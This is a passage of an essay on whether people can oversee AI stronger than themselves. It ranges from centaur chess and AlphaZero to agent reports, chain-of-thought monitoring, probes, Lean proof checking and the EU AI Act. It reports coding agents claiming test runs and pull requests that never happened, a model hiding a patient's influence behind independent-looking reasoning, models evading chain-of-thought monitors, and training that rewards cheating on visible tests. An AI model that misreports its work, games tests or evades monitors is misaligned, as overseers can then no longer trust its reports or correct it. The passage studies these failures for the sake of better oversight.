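Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with much stronger versions. The two realistic choosers no longer improved the result, but the almost ideal one would still have improved it considerably. The weaker partner sometimes still had the better move, but the realistic choosers could not reliably tell when. The simulation used an imitation of a human player, so it does not prove the same about people, who can also ask an engine to analyze a position again.

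Even after chess engines surpassed them, people could help by deciding which engine to trust when two disagreed, but programs can now do this too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that researchers combined up to ten differently trained versions of AlphaZero, and that the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

Gwern Branwen concluded from chess, as *Gwern about centaurs* summarises it, that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years. A commenter objected that chess, unlike most human work, has fixed rules and no hidden information. Branwen replied that Kasparov and others had been happy to generalise from chess when it favoured people. That is a fair criticism of them, but it does not answer the objection. Even in chess, the combination stayed useful for more than ten years, counting from 1998. How long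 a combination stays useful probably depends on how quickly the machines improve and how much of the job's information they can access, so a figure from chess is a poor guide to medicine or engineering.

### Learning from a stronger machine

People who cannot improve a machine's moves may still improve their own by studying the machine's. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment by Schut and colleagues with AlphaZero, which had learned chess without seeing any human games. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas about a position. They kept the ideas that were missing from human games and that another learner could pick up. Four elite grandmasters then did better on a test after studying positions that illustrated these ideas.

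The experiment shows that a person can learn some of the ideas a superhuman machine developed on its own. But four players are too few to show how large or lasting the benefit is, and a grandmaster can learn from an example that would mean nothing to most people. Researchers also had to extract and select the ideas first, so the players might not have learned them from ordinary use of AlphaZero.

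A 2023 study of Go covered many more players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and the quality of these new moves improved. Some of the improvement may come from memorising programs' opening moves, and the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Still, the increase in good new moves suggests that players did more than copy AlphaGo's most famous games.

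Training with a machine can leave gaps in a person's skills. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) estimated the effect of chess computers by comparing places that got them at different times. Players improved by practising against a computer, especially since human partners were scarce, but they did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computer did not make them.

All these people became better at playing unaided, and mathematicians may similarly improve by studying proofs that AI has found. This does not mean that they could correct the machine, since a grandmaster who has absorbed a few of AlphaZero's ideas is still much weaker than AlphaZero. Learning would keep people useful as reviewers only if they improved about as fast as the machines did. It is more promising as a way to preserve the understanding people need to ask sensible questions, explain decisions to others, or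 carry on when the machine is unavailable.

### Aims, local knowledge and responsibility

The accuracy formula applies only once somebody has decided what counts as a right answer. The rules settle this in chess, but the town has no rule for how much disruption to accept to get a bridge that lasts longer. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that when a machine is much better at individual decisions, people can still contribute by setting its objectives, choosing tools, handling exceptions and governing its use. Chess shows that machines can take over the choice of tools, but setting objectives is different, because a machine that chose better bridges by its own standards would not be making the choice on the town's behalf.

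People may also have information that the machine lacks. In *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that people excel at parts of a task that need contextual understanding and emotional intelligence. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient stopped taking their tablets last week. If the software recommends a higher dose because the tablets seem not to be working, the doctor should overrule it. Usually, it would be even better for the doctor to enter this fact before the software makes a recommendation. That raises *a* itself and avoids the risk that the doctor will also overrule good advice. An interface could therefore help more by having people enter facts at the start than by having them approve the answer at the end. This won't always be enough, because the doctor may not realise that the missed tablets matter until they see the recommendation for a higher dose.

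Responsibility can be a reason to keep a person involved even when they don't improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to ask whether people do better with AI than without it. A patient may want someone who can explain a decision, listen to objections and answer for the result. But a reviewer who will be blamed for every mistake they miss has a strong reason to overrule the machine whenever they feel unsure, and may introduce more errors than they fix. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they can do well, such as deciding which cases the machine may handle, measuring how often it is wrong and withdrawing it if it gets worse. The head of a radiology department could do all of this without being able to read a scan as well as the software.

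## Does what the machine shows stay accurate and readable?

The head of a radiology department can withdraw software that has got worse only if there is an accurate account of what it did. An interface can display only what the system makes available, which for an AI agent means its report of its work, the text in which it reasons before acting, and the numbers inside the model. People often miss errors even when the record is accurate, and they are worse off when it is not.

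### An agent's report and its log

When a coding agent finishes a job, it writes a short report of what it did. The software that runs the agent separately logs every file it opened and every command it ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the reports with the logs in 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. They used a language model to pick out the claims in each report, then matched each one to an action in the log.

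The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that something went wrong.

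A report can reasonably leave actions out, because one that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The 9.4 percent figure also counts all actions equally, while users care far more about some than others. About 0.3 percent of the logged actions looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Someone who asked an agent to tidy their files would want to read about those and could do without the rest.

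Whether the claims are true matters more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of the harder cases by hand and found a supporting action in the log for only 36. Some of their examples follow.

| The agent's claim | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no test run |
| "Created PR #117." | Checks on an earlier automated run, but no command that creates a pull request |
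| "Committed merge resolution." | The merge, the edits and the commit |

A language model that judged the same 99 claims accepted 37 that the human reader rejected and rejected only seven that the reader accepted, which shows a problem with using a second model to check reports. The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of verdict, so it does not show how often reports are wrong overall.

The reports also drifted in a particular direction. Agents abandoned 28 percent of the steps they had planned, on average. To find out whether their reports reflected this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

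repair = *C*(report, plan) − *C*(report, log)

where *C* is the share of the report's actions that appear in the same order in the plan or the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file and edits it twice. If its report mentions an edit and a test run, the plan contains both and the log only one, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The median score was zero, which means that reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse, since most reports contain so few claims. Still, it suggests that a report is least reliable about the course of the work when the agent has changed course, which is when the user most needs to know.

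An interface can correct some of this without relying on the agent. It could link each claim to the logged action behind it and flag any claimed result, such as passing tests, that has no check in the log. Better training also helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports. Astra, released in September 2026, misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

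### Why models write out their reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can do only limited calculation for each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps, as people do when they multiply long numbers on paper. Developers strengthen this behavior through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of text that led to good answers more likely.

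Nothing in this process rewards the model for describing its calculation accurately. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model learns to write whatever helps it produce a good output, while people use the text to find out what the model is doing. Whether the text is useful for that is partly luck.

Models' written reasoning has been fairly informative so far, because on a hard enough task a model cannot do all the steps between one token and the next and has to write some of them down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as forcing models to reveal their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. They included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the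 UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which rarely publish together. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and recommended reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods. They also asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect the reasoning.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that standard models still could not do long sequences of reasoning without visible text, and that this would probably stay true in the near future. It added that reading the text would not catch harms that require no complex reasoning.

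### Testing the text with a hint

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to tell what the model is doing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with long multiplication. A model that skips the step "2 × 2 = 4" has left out part of its calculation, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 is 4 can still follow it. Conversely, a chain of thought can contain everything relevant in a form nobody can read.

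To test faithfulness, researchers plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. They ask the same multiple-choice question many times with the hint and many times without it. The effect of the hint is

effect = *p*(hinted answer, with hint) − *p*(hinted answer, without hint)

Suppose a model picks answer B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 runs with it. The hint accounts for about 60 of those 80 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 24 of the 80 runs, it leaves out the real cause at least 36 times, and a reader would think the model had worked out the answer itself. In a related test, a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint made a difference.

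Small samples can mislead here. Guan and colleagues once saw monitorability appear to fall late in a training run, but the planted change had almost stopped affecting the model's answers, so there was little influence for the monitor to detect. They now use some of the runs to decide whether an effect exists and the others to measure how well the monitor detects it. A hint test also covers only the influences researchers thought to plant, which may not include the ones that matter most in practice.

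### Larger models show less of their reasoning

Measurements from the second half of 2026 suggest that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning is shrinking. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about six minutes. A model can now do much longer pieces of reasoning without writing them down.

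In its own tests with a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was often short, and sometimes empty, and left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests.

In one of the tests where it stayed open, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. A doctor who read that reasoning would think the software had confirmed the patient's view, when it had partly copied that view. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, although its reasoning was less candid than Sol's.

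Models have also got better at following instructions about what their reasoning should look like. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, but by September it reported that Astra could control its reasoning far better than its predecessors. This is worrying because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to evade a monitor. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to, though it apparently could not hide the reasoning that a hard task requires inside unrelated text. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its reasoning also caught far more. AISI's tests of control likewise used explicit instructions, and even recent models had difficulty following them over tens of thousands of words.

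Ordinary progress seems to explain much of the change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Developers try to lower it because models with lower perplexity are generally more capable, but those models also solve more problems without writing anything down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and cites reports that Astra passes each token through the same layers several times, which would let it do more work between written words. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects its models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models grow.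 AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they anticipated.

The loss also makes apparent improvements in behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI reran about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so part of the improvement could come from reasoning that reveals less. Simulated office work avoids this problem because OpenAI scored it by what the models did. There, the share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome fell from 18.8 to 3.4 percent. Astra probably does behave better, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the first comparison suggests.

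Outsiders have little information to judge by. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-signed the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI did report this one. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four measures that developers should publish, and finds that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes all four.

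Most users have never seen much of a model's reasoning. Only 11.5 percent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and half of those texts were no more than about 40 characters long, which suggests that the software had recorded summaries rather than full reasoning. The main readers of full chains of thought are other models, which the developer runs as automated checks. When the text becomes less revealing, those checks get worse, even though the user's screen may look the same as before.

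### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, which occur whether or not the model writes anything down. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, wants to use interpretability tools as a kind of interface. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after long discussions with Olah, describes several ways this could help.

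One is to learn from the model. Google Translate shows its users only a translation, but its network must have learned a great deal about how languages work to produce it. Olah imagines a "microscope AI" that would let people explore this knowledge directly and then decide for themselves what to do with it. The grandmasters who studied ideas extracted from AlphaZero did something like this. A microscope AI would leave all action to people, but Olah largely agrees with Gwern Branwen that agents will be more competitive.

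Olah also suggests using these tools to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, since feedback on the answer alone rewards a model that is right for a bad reason. But Olah and colleagues warn that developers who reward a model for looking right in their interface may end up with one that fools them.

Researchers disagree about how much such an interface could explain. Olah thinks people could in principle translate a whole network into code they can understand, although the code might be as long as a large operating system's. Olah also expects the concepts inside models to become clearer as models approach human ability, then stranger as they pass it. If that is right, the interface will work less well on models beyond human ability, where people need it most.

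The tools of 2026 can show a non-specialist rather little. A common one is the probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside a model and calculates a score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *x*'s are the model's internal numbers at one point in its processing. Researchers set the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training the probe on many examples labelled, for instance, as honest or deceptive. The probe can then give the user something like a warning light. The light might come on when an agent writes a misleading report, but it would not show what was misleading, and it may miss kinds of deception that were not in the examples. OpenAI says it is still investigating this sort of monitoring, among other alternatives to reading the chain of thought.

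Other methods show in more detail which internal patterns contributed to an answer, but a specialist usually has to choose the patterns, name them and judge whether the names fit. The font tool by Carter and Nielsen shows what an easier version could look like. However, amateurs can use it because they see immediately whether a letter has become bolder, and nobody can see whether a plan has become more honest that way.

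### When the display becomes the target

Olah's warning applies to reports and chains of thought as well as to probes. Suppose developers train a model on

reward = quality of the work + quality of the display

The model can earn the second part of the reward by improving how it works or by making the same work look better on the display. Training favours whichever change is easier to find. A report that tired users approve quickly can drift for the same reason, even when nobody intended to reward the report.

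Anwar and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained a small model to write programs that passed visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. The trained model often cheated by writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor flagged only 1.4 percent of these programs.

Never training on the display is probably necessary but not enough to keep it accurate and readable. Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure on its models' chains of thought, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to Astra's. Astra's control over its reasoning still grew during reinforcement learning.

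Decisions unrelated to monitoring can also make a model's reasoning less readable. Developers like short chains of thought because long ones cost more money. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to shorten its reasoning, then had another model rate the text from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that it contained every step and an unaided person could fully understand it. After 200 rounds of training, the average score on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48, though the text was still mostly readable.

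Even a display that developers use only for inspection can become a target indirectly. Olah's first hope for interpretability is that developers will inspect each new model, throw away any that have learned something dangerous, and train another. Suppose a fraction *f* of the models they train are flawed, the inspection misses a fraction *m* of the flawed ones, and good models always pass. Among the models that pass, the flawed share is

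*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*)

If the inspection misses one flawed model in ten and half of all models are flawed, about 9 percent of those that pass will be flawed. If nine models in ten are flawed, the figure is 47 percent. Retrying works well when most attempts are good, but when most are bad, the developers mainly select for flaws their tools cannot detect.

### Training models to be checkable

Some researchers instead train models to be easy to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a strong model for correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model accepted as correct. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept, and used these to make the weaker model harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the strong model's honest solutions. However, the strong model's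 accuracy improved less than that of a model trained only to get the answer right. The method also needs problems with known answers, which excludes most of what people ask agents to do.

Anwar and colleagues avoid using a checker at all. They have the model attempt each problem several times and reward a chain of thought for making its own answer predictable:

reward = log [ *p*(answer, given its own reasoning) / average *p*(answer, given each attempt's reasoning) ]

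Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, before it is divided by the length of the answer. If the reasoning were so vague that the answer was equally likely after any of the four texts, the reward would be log 1, which is zero. Because no monitor takes part, the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one. Another constraint discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given text, since it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code.

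They used this method to repair the small model that had learned to cheat.

| Version of the model | Cheating programs flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the constraint | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding the model just for writing more raised detection only to 3.9 percent, so the gain did not come from length. In the experiment with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56 percent of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. Performance on two other sets of questions held steady or improved. The main drawback in these tests was extra text rather than lost accuracy.

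These results are encouraging, but the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the cheating programs, and the researchers had deliberately damaged the models before repairing them. The reward favours reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer, so it can also favour a false justification. Astra's independent-looking grounds for agreeing with a patient, for example, would score highly. Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness tended to improve along with the reward, so this problem may matter less in practice. Running a hint test on a large model before and after this kind of training would help to settle whether it does.

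## Can people check results they cannot follow? The case of machine-checked proofs

Readable reasoning helps only if someone has time to read it. In mathematics, people can be sure a machine's result is right without following its reasoning, as long as the machine writes its proof in a form that a simple program can check.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, where every expression has one exact meaning. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. This very short example comes from de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*:

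```
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The first line defines "large" as the natural number 38. The second line states that 37 is less than "large", and the proof follows the symbol `:=`. The words "by decide" make Lean settle the question by calculation and turn the calculation into a full proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of that proof against fixed rules of logic. If somebody changed 38 to 36, Lean would reject the proof.

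The kernel only checks a proof, so it doesn't have to find one or judge whether its author is trustworthy. It is therefore as reliable for a superhuman prover as for a student. A persuasive argument might sway a person judging a debate between two AI models, but it has no effect on the kernel. A longer proof mainly takes more computer time to check. This makes the kernel the strongest example of an interface that does not weaken as the machine improves.

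*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains how much easier it has become to produce formal proofs, which a computer can check. Referees could not fully verify Thomas Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

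### Reading the statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem concerns only positive whole numbers. People would probably notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

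A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a highest value, meaning there is a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every point *y*. Suppose an AI translating this into Lean swaps the order, so that for every *y* there is an *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). This is true of any function, because *x* can be the same point as *y*. Lean would accept a proof of it, and someone who saw only the theorem's name and the successful check would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

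In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested ways to catch such errors on 2,183 pairs of ordinary-language and formal statements. A language model acting as judge caught 63 percent of the faulty translations. Their method, which tests what each statement implies, caught 90 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the correct ones. For instance, it follows quickly from the correct extreme value theorem that the function has an upper limit, but not from the swapped version.

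This method is useful for screening, but its definition of "equivalent" is too broad. Mohammad and Sheikh treat two statements as equivalent if each provably implies the other, which is true of any two proven theorems, including the extreme value theorem and 1 + 1 = 2. The method presumably works because the computer has only 30 seconds to prove each implication. *M2F* (2026) describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean in which people make the final check of each statement, since a model reviewing the translation may miss the same errors as the translator.

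Some statements are hard for people to check too. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for its long proof. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. A proof is fairly good evidence against errors that make the theorem false, but it is no evidence against errors that make it easier to prove, like the swap in the extreme value theorem. So although the kernel stays reliable as AI improves, people may have to read much more to know what it has checked.

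### Trusting the kernel

People also have to trust the kernel itself, and in July 2026 it had a serious bug. Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. The disproof was invalid, but both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in an old version of nanoda. De Moura's team had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

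Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the value of second checkers after this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence that second checkers help. An OpenAI researcher had used a specialised AI to search the kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. Several checkers are therefore safer than one, provided they don't share bugs.

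A more capable prover could still search the checkers for bugs instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent do this without being asked, but he decided that Lean needed a checker that was itself proved correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this led to the checker con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote both the program and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory has no contradictions. Bugs in the compiler could still cause errors, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language.

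People will always have to trust something, but they can limit what they must trust to a few small programs. Experts can spend months examining such a program before anyone relies on it, and it then checks millions of proofs. An agent, by contrast, produces a new trace for somebody to read with every task.

### A proof of 17 million lines

In November 2026 these methods faced their hardest test. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture, made in 1859, that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected value. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper. At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read it.

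Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that Buzzard had published the week before.

| Question | What the volunteers found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. |
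| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to the one in Mathlib. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it. |

The first answer is especially convincing because Loeffler and Stoll published their work on the formal statement 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. The second answer also matters, because an audit is more independent when the auditors have their own equipment, and few people own a computer that can handle so much code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

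Alessandro Masullo's proof, a 940-page draft written without AI in ordinary mathematical language, appeared the same day. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours. Mathematicians knew that Alpöge's proof was right even though they could not read it, but they did not know whether Masullo's readable proof was right.

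Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026), it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Torres, expects extracting the ideas to take years. Kai Williams notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere.

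This matters because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between old ones. The check confirmed what they expected without giving them the new mathematics they hoped for.

### How mathematicians want results released

Many mathematicians had complained about a lack of explanation before the Riemann proof. On 6 October OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of them, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only ten results came with the prompts that produced them.

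When Buzzard looked at 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main result. One of these papers concerns a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main theorem. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but three cases are weak evidence because more than half of the papers had no code.

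Henry Yuen, an expert in the field of one of the results, thought its written proof had too much routine preparation and introduced the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Yuen adds in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the whole release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026) rejects that complaint in *The Mathocalypse* but wants to keep human understanding central, since people who grasped the new ideas could use them in many other ways.

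Some mathematicians did learn from the written papers straight away. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes recognising one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. He would probably not have spotted it so quickly from a Lean proof alone.

Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They produced a Lean version the next day, and OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Experts can study the written proof and rely on Lean to check its correctness, but the two versions may not contain the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations,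 which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. If so, the formal proof can still be valid, but Lean's check doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

Translating a proof into Lean can even hide errors. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs and found that it misrepresented 2 percent of their correct steps but 18 percent of their incorrect ones. The system often corrected a small slip, such as a missing operation on a matrix, because Lean would not accept the step otherwise.

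People can also do the explaining themselves. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. As Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they credited AI with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Their readers therefore get an argument that at least three people have understood. But this takes expert time, and mathematicians could not do it for hundreds of results a day.

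Formal proofs can make that work easier. De Moura recalls that a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze and simplified its proof without fully understanding it. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura describes a formal proof as a map in which a reader can click on any definition and trace what depends on it. This is an advantage over a printed paper, but readers need a guide to a map with 17 million lines. Shortening a proof also helps. Hales mentions a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

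### Proofs about software

Programmers can use the same approach by stating what a program must do and proving that it does so for every permitted input, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody tried. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work, and those for the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries.

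These proofs cover particular security properties. One kind shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and their inputs are no larger than a fixed size. Within those limits, the proof covers every possible input, which testing could not do. It doesn't show that the library calculates the right answer.

Errors can also lie outside what a proof covers. Someone who attacked a formally verified program found two bugs, neither of which contradicted its proofs. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no written requirement ruled out. The other was in supporting software that the proofs assumed to be correct. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that mistakes in a specification can be as dangerous as mistakes in the code, and that the seL4 team had to revise its specification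 many times before it matched what they wanted.

### Why few aims can be formal statements

A proof lets people be sure that a statement is true, and often that is all they need. Mathematicians whose papers assumed the Riemann hypothesis can now rely on those results without reading Alpöge's code. But they need to understand the proof to adapt its argument to a new problem, explain it to students, or notice that a different question would have been more useful. Similarly, the grandmasters who learned ideas from AlphaZero had to study examples before they could use them, because knowing that its moves were good was not enough.

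Assurance also requires an exact statement of what the proof should show, which is hard to write even for simple aims. Mathematicians have spent centuries making their definitions exact, and the owner of the shop with the online booking page has far less time. The owner might ask for a proof that no two appointments ever overlap, but a page that refuses every booking would satisfy this. If the owner adds that the page must accept any request for a free slot, it might accept one at three in the morning. Somebody has to notice each omission before it can be corrected, and a more capable AI may be better at finding solutions that meet the wording but not the owner's intent.

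Other aims have no obvious formal version. The owner wants customers to find the page pleasant to use, and the town council wants the disruption from building a bridge to be bearable. Both aims depend on what people think when they see the result, and people may change their minds. Someone could substitute a number, such as a limit on the days the road is closed, but the council would still have to decide whether that limit reflected what residents cared about.

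A proof can still protect part of a task. An agent that tidies a folder could prove that its script never touches a file outside that folder and never deletes anything without keeping a copy. But it could not prove that it had kept the right draft of a contract, because that depends on which draft the user and the other party agreed to, and the files may not record that agreement.

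## Can rules keep people in a loop that costs speed?

Lawmakers often require a person to supervise a machine when no proof can settle whether it has done the right thing. Companies may not keep supervisors voluntarily if rivals can work faster without them, but a law can require every company to keep them. The law then has to specify what the supervisor must be able to do. A European law on AI and an American military directive on autonomous weapons are both meant to specify this, partly through requirements for the interface.

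### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and recognising faces at a distance. Companies that develop these systems must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee the systems effectively. The table compares the abilities Article 14 requires overseers to have with the conditions Passi and Singh consider necessary for oversight.

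| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
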